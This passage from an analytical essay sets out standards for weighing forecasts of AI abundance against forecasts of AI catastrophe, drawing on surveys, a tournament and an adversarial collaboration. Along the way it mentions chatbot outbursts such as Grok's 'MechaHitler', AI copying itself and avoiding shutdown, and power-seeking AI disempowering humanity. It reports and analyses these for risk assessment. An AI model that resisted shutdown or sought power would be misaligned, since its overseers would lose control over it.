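| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario assumes nearly all the AI capabilities that the upside argument requires, yet the economists still expected growth of only 3.5 percent, no faster than America's in the 1990s. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates that an extra percentage point of growth would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050. But 3.5 percent is far below the 10 percent growth in Jones's model or the 15 percent in Korinek's extreme scenario. The economists' median upper estimate, which they thought growth had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, was 7 percent.

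Their reasons included slow adoption, ageing populations, shortages of power and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. The first three are testable claims about causes, while the last is the same base rate that believers in abundance reject.

Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the economy in 2050 came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. So a few more years of surprising benchmark results might not narrow the disagreement.

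Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, which closed in February 2026, before most of the year's acceleration. Medians can also hide beliefs about extreme outcomes. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance to extinction, 5 percent to growth of 30 percent a year and 90 percent to growth of 2.5 percent would report a median of 2.5 percent. So could someone who thinks both extremes are impossible. The study is good evidence that economists find explosive growth unlikely, but it can't show whether they find it unlikely enough to ignore.

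### Which forecasts have come due

As of December 2026, people can grade the forecasts in the upper part of this table but not those in the lower part.

| Forecast | When people can grade it |
|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contests and 38 of the tournament's questions | Now |
| *AI 2027* on 2025 and most of 2026 | Now |
| Musk on AI smarter than any human by 2025 or 2026 | Now, but people can dispute the wording |
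| Anthropic on powerful AI | Early 2027 |
| The *AI 2027* authors on AI that outperforms the best researchers | End of 2027 |
| Amodei on unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | 2030 |
| Economists on growth if progress is rapid | From 2030, and only if progress is rapid |
| Grace's researchers on machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The tournament's estimates of extinction | 2100, and only if people survive |

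On two questions, people with competing views have made different forecasts for 2030. Economists expect unemployment of about 6 percent even after rapid AI progress, well below Amodei's range. One of the tournament's questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, which the experts gave a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. If he does, the odds favoring the experts' view over the superforecasters' will rise ninefold, but if he doesn't, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters' view by only about 9 percent.

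Nearly all the forecasts that people can grade so far concern how capable AI becomes and how fast. Very few forecasts about whether developers can control it have come due, but *AI 2027* contained one. It predicted that in 2025 AI products would no longer cause unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample but couldn't decide whether it counts, since users had partly provoked it. Either way, one chatbot's outbursts are weak evidence about whether people can control a machine more capable than they are.

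## Standards that treat both arguments alike

Past forecasts can't yet show whether people can control highly capable AI, so anyone judging the upside or the downside argument now has to judge its reasoning. People tend to be stricter with reasoning when they dislike the conclusion, and the standards below make it harder to treat the two arguments differently for that reason. They apply equally to people who expect AI to change little.

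### Exchange the outcomes

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Readers tended to find the study they agreed with more convincing, and asking them to be unbiased made no difference. They were less biased when asked whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its result had gone the other way.

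Readers can test an argument about AI by applying its reasoning to the opposite conclusion. For example, "nobody can rule out that AI will cure ageing, so any delay may lead to millions of deaths" becomes "nobody can rule out that AI will kill everyone, so any progress may lead to billions of deaths". Someone who accepts one and dismisses the other is reacting to the conclusion. Another common argument is that governments should act on the risk of an AI disaster because many AI researchers think it is plausible. Anyone who finds that sufficient should also accept that governments should fund AI if as many researchers think abundance is plausible.

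The exchange tests a way of reasoning, and people misuse it when they apply it to factual claims. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that few possible futures suit human beings. The claim that most do would need different evidence, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

A related test, from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), considers a change in the opposite direction. People who think that raising some quantity would do more harm than good, and that lowering it would too, should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If they can't, they may prefer it because they are used to it, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. One study the paper cites asked Californians to choose among combinations of electricity price and reliability. Among people with reliable service, 60 percent chose to keep it and 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service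 that another group had. In that other group, 58 percent chose to keep their service and 6 percent chose the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord were writing about improving human intelligence, but their reasoning also applies to the pace of AI development, which can likewise be increased or decreased. Someone who opposes both slowing it and speeding it up should explain why the current pace, set by investment and chip production, happens to be right. They could point to the expense and disruption of changing course, which might also justify the United States keeping its old units of measurement. They could also appeal to risk, but only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, since unforeseen effects can be good as well as bad.

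In a second version of the test, a poison gets into the water supply and slightly dulls everyone's mind, and a permanent gene therapy makes up for the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were originally. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that enhancement would have been good in the first place.

The answer is less obvious when the test is applied to AI. Suppose a chip shortage slows AI, governments pay for better algorithms to make up for it, and then the shortage ends. AI will then advance faster than it did before the shortage. It could be reasonable to want to slow it down again, because safety research may not have sped up too. So the test shows that someone needs to give a reason for their position, but not that they lack one. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test is less decisive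 for very large changes, so it is more useful for judging a 10 percent change in spending on AI than for deciding whether to build superintelligence.

### Name the comparison class first

Estimates based on past cases depend heavily on which cases people count, so forecasters should choose the cases, and give their reasons, before looking up how those cases turned out. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting a forecast from a class of similar cases, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later made this a standard procedure for estimating the cost of large construction projects. Medical researchers follow a similar rule when they register the main outcome a trial will measure before collecting the data.

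Most people who argue about AI already know roughly what each reference class implies. A partial remedy is to let an opponent name a class too and to report both results. An economist who compares AI with the farming and industrial revolutions should also say what happened to growth after electricity and computers. Someone who compares humanity with species displaced by a cleverer one should count how many of those species survived. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that one participant in their study became less worried about AI partly because of learning more about how often other species died out once humans arose.

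This standard is easy to abuse by insisting on a class whose members share little with AI except that people made bold claims about them. Failed prophecies are the usual example.

### State what would be observed first

A claim about 2100 can be tested soon only if it implies something about the next few years. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends that forecasting tournaments reward people for finding early-warning signs as well as for making accurate forecasts.

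A useful sign must be able to change a belief in both directions. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent and names an event with a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present estimate:

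(0.2 × 6.2) + (0.8 × 29.7) = 25.

Someone who says that a serious AI accident would make them much more afraid of AI should become slightly less afraid with each year that passes without one. Likewise, someone who would treat a wave of successful AI-designed drugs as evidence of coming abundance should lose some confidence if the drugs keep failing in trials.

People can get around this standard by naming something that would happen anyway, such as another high exam score for an AI system.

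### Count the steps

An argument is *conjunctive* if every step must be true for it to work, and *disjunctive* if any one of several routes is enough. Five steps with an 80 percent chance each give a conjunctive conclusion a 33 percent chance, while five separate routes with a 20 percent chance each give a disjunctive conclusion a 67 percent chance.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith counted the steps of the downside argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that, by 2070, people would be able to build sufficiently capable AI (65 percent) and would have strong incentives to do so (80 percent). He then estimated that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (40 percent), that some systems would seek power in harmful ways (65 percent), that they would end up disempowering humanity (40 percent) and that this would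 be an existential catastrophe (95 percent). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5 percent.

He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can produce a badly wrong estimate. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each and arrived at an estimate of about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. The calculation took little account of the fact that a candidate who clears one hurdle is usually more likely to clear the next.

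People who worry about AI often list what must go right for humanity to survive. If ten companies build superintelligence and each has a 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60 percent. This calculation assumes that each company's outcome is independent of the others. If the companies use the same methods and all succeed or fail together, the chance remains 95 percent.

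The optimistic argument also has both forms. AI could improve medicine through new drugs, better diagnosis or cheaper trials, and any one of these would help. Ending scarcity requires plentiful energy, materials and automated labour, and people must also have access to what the machines produce.

Anyone can make a probability look small by splitting an argument into more steps, or large by listing more routes to the outcome. A good check is to estimate the outcome and its opposite separately. If someone multiplies the probabilities of the steps and gets a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, then does the same for avoiding it and gets 20 percent, the other 75 percent is unaccounted for.

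### Include both tails

Every calculation about a policy should include the extremely good and bad outcomes of both adopting the policy and not adopting it. Bostrom and Ord make this point about human enhancement, which might create new dangers but might also help people deal with pandemics. Similarly, supporters of an AI pause should count the cures it would delay and the dangers that AI might have helped prevent. People who want to speed AI up should count the chance that it escapes control.

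A single probability can hide how little anyone knows about an extreme outcome. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so a range may represent what we know more accurately than a single figure.

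When forecasts are given as ranges, people can cheat by quoting the top of the range for one outcome and the bottom for the other. An activist might say that AI could kill everyone but nobody has shown that it will cure cancer. An investor might do the reverse, citing a possible cure for cancer while dismissing any deaths from AI as unproven.

### Justify unequal weights

Some decision rules, including precautionary ones, count losses more heavily than gains. That can be reasonable, but anyone who uses such a rule should justify it, because the wording of a choice can change what people choose. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord retell, Tversky and Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme would "save 200", 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programme meant that "400 will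 die", only 22 percent preferred it.

A rule should therefore give the same answer after someone rewords the choice. Patients who need a cure still matter if people call its late arrival a "missed gain" and deaths from an AI accident a "loss". Likewise, people who call delay a form of killing should not dismiss deaths from haste as bad luck. An unequal rule is not always biased, though, because whatever words people use, extinction is harder to recover from than a ten-year delay.

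### Arguments about motives

Many people reject a forecast because of who benefits from it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on hype about a technology and adds to it. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, connects this idea to talk of AI doom.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their makers claim, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The software is not that accurate. A law based on his fear might ban it at protests but still let employers use it to judge job applicants, and would also support the makers' claim that it works.

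Critics make the broader charge that AI companies profit from fear as well as hope. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), talk of extinction could make a company's products seem powerful, attract investors, draw attention away from copyright and surveillance, and let executives call for regulation that wouldn't affect their simpler products. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that executives who warn of disaster present themselves as the only people who can prevent it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

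Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the concern about extinction. They also note that many academics and others with no stake in AI companies signed the best-known public warning. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy similarly argue in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) that an obscure and unintuitive subject would have been an odd choice for think tanks and charities that wanted to make money.

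Even proving that someone had a motive for making an argument wouldn't refute it. Suppose an umbrella seller tells you it will rain. Her word is no evidence about the weather if she says so every morning, but if she shows you a radar image of an approaching storm, you can judge the image regardless of what she sells.

Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its own research depends partly on records that only a few people have seen, so its financial interest is a good reason for caution. But anyone can check the argument that a machine with the wrong goals might resist being switched off. People who speak against their own financial interest deserve somewhat more trust. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI.

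Almost everyone in the debate has some motive. Andreessen invests in technology companies. MIRI relies on donations, and its leaders have a book to sell. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, but that doesn't make the paper's reasoning wrong. Sceptics have reputations for good sense to protect. If companies gain from talk of both doom and abundance, their motives can't show which is more likely, or that AI will change little. The claim that AI will change little needs its own evidence.

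### Opponents who look for evidence together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people with opposing views agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues describe one on AI, organised in April and May 2023 by the institute that ran the 2022 forecasting tournament. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them recommended by the funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in effective altruism. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years.

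The sceptics began by reading the main arguments for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 cruxes. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

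| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, so people who argue about the next benchmark result are unlikely to change their minds about extinction when they see it.

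The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 percent chance. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

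The sceptics and the concerned participants also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from what happened to large animals when humans arrived. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. One reader disputed this because the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

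Participants in such projects often fail to agree. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Rosenberg and colleagues also had a small sample of 22 participants, chosen for their strong disagreement. The project's biggest gap is its focus on catastrophe. Researchers could run a matching project on abundance with people who expect explosive growth and economists who expect 3 percent, and ask both groups what they would need to see by 2030 to change their minds.

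### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens. Such forecasts could help governments choose policies, but they are easy to misread. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of forecasting whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already bad. The forecast would then be right, but it wouldn't show that electing Democrats harms the economy.

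The same problem affects a forecast about pausing AI. Suppose that AI is equally likely to look alarming or reassuring in five years and that a pause always cuts the risk of extinction by 40 percent.

| | AI looks alarming | AI looks reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of extinction without a pause | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of extinction with a pause | 6% | 0.6% |

If there is a pause, there is an 80 percent chance that AI looked alarming, so the overall risk is

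(0.8 × 6%) + (0.2 × 0.6%) = 4.9%.

If there is no pause, the risk is

(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 1%) = 2.8%.

A correct conditional forecast would therefore make pausing look dangerous even though pausing always helps. Forecasts about subsidies could instead make them look better than they are. If governments subsidise AI mainly when it is already doing well, growth will be higher after subsidies even if the subsidies achieve nothing.

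Forecasters can reduce the problem by also conditioning on whatever might cause both events, such as how alarming AI looks. That quickly creates more combinations than people can handle, but AI forecasters can work through them easily. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, though in a test about a year earlier they did much worse on conditional ones. Researchers are now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Real events can't be replayed this way, so success in the game would be only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting them. AI progress is also hard for any forecaster to predict. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

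### Plans for several futures

People who can't agree on probabilities may still agree on a plan. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed *robust decision making* for such cases. Planners test a proposal against many possible futures, find the ones in which it fails badly, and revise it. They look for a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them.

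One way to compare plans is by *regret*, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. The scores here are invented.

| Policy | Abundance is within reach | AI is very dangerous | AI changes little | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | 100 | −100 | 8 | 100 |
| Build in stages, stopping if tests fail | 80 | −20 | 10 | 20 |
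| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Regret counts a missed gain the same as an equal loss. Building in stages does best here, but only because the scores are based on the assumption that the tests catch most of the danger. If the tests caught very little, building in stages might score −90 in the dangerous future and have a largest regret of 90, hardly better than the other options, so a compromise isn't automatically robust. Planners can also get the answer they want by leaving out a future. People with opposing views should therefore help choose which futures to include.

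Some measures already have support from people with very different forecasts. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team published a list of points they agreed on. They supported transparency and auditing for AI companies, and wanted governments to be able to detect a secret intelligence explosion.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen's claim that delaying AI is a form of murder fails when the outcomes are exchanged. If it is murder to let people die when AI could have saved them, it should also be murder to let people die when caution could have saved them, and he doesn't accept that. He does pass the reversal test, because he thinks slower progress would be worse and faster progress better.

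His comparison class, three centuries of technology and markets, is a sensible basis for expecting people to get richer. But American incomes rose by about 2 percent a year for much of that time, which doesn't justify expecting intelligence and energy to grow without limit. He gives no dates or probabilities, so no early observation could count against his prediction. He also treats abundance as the natural result of free markets and doesn't separate the steps it requires, one of which is that machines far more capable than people do what people want.

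The manifesto includes almost nothing about the chance of very bad outcomes. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas behind a long campaign to demoralise society, which questions people's motives when he should be estimating a probability. He calls the precautionary principle deeply immoral for the suffering it causes, but he also weighs harms unequally, counting deaths from delay and ignoring possible deaths from haste. A manifesto doesn't have to be a forecast, but Andreessen uses this one to tell societies what to do, and on most of these standards he gives them too little basis for following his advice.

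### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument holds up better when the outcomes are swapped, because it is about how training works and doesn't rely on how terrible extinction would be. Their fallback argument, that a 50% chance of disaster is more than enough reason to stop, is weaker, because someone who gives abundance a 50% chance could equally claim more than enough reason to hurry. Both sides need to compare what happens if they act with what happens if they don't.

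They openly treat AI as an exception because it can plan. That is the right kind of reason, but it leaves them relying on analogies. One of their main analogies is to evolution, which favoured people who sought energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. This analogy shows that a selection process can produce unintended tastes, but not how often AI training will do so.

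Their treatment of early evidence is the book's weakest point. They argue that some endings are easy to predict even when the path isn't, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water. They also argue that engineers can test only systems too weak to take over, and that success with those may not carry over to stronger ones. This has some merit, but if good behaviour in today's systems is hardly reassuring, bad behaviour can't be very alarming either, because the possible changes in a belief have to average out to zero.

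For an AI system to cause catastrophe, it has to become powerful enough, acquire the wrong goals and defeat any attempt to stop it, but one such system from any developer is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think each step is nearly certain, so they don't need a rule that gives losses extra weight. A reader who puts the risk at 1 percent would need such a rule, or would have to show that the harm from stopping development is smaller than the risk it removes. That harm includes delayed cures. It also includes a risk of disaster, since Yudkowsky and Soares want states to be willing to destroy forbidden data centres by force, which could start a war.

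### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same standard to AI's benefits and harms. They accept that if hospitals and companies adopt AI slowly, both its benefits and many of its harms will arrive slowly. They compare AI to technologies such as electricity and the internet, a comparison that suits their claims about hospitals and factories better than it suits AI companies that automate their own research.

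They also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. If Alexander is right about the latest AI forecasters, that prediction is in doubt, though matching the best humans falls short of clearly beating a team of them. If the prediction fails, that would weaken their view that human ability is close to the limit on such tasks, but it would be much weaker evidence about how fast hospitals will change.

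The moderate forecast also depends on several steps, even though it describes what usually happens. AI will remain a normal technology for decades only if every route to a sudden upheaval fails. If there were three independent routes with a 15 percent chance each, the chance that all three failed would be 0.85³, or about 61 percent. Those figures are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would choose a lower chance for each route, but they have to defend their estimates just as Carlsmith had to defend his.

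"AI as Normal Technology" warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal, for instance by concentrating power. The same calculation should include the harm of treating AI as normal when it isn't. The paper partly allows for this by recommending *resilience*, meaning that societies should prepare to limit and recover from damage whatever its cause. Resilience would help with many accidents and attacks, but nobody could recover from extinction. The paper also treats the two sides unequally by placing the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Its reason, that the state must justify limits on freedom, is a serious one, but it doesn't make the forecast that AI will be normal any more likely.
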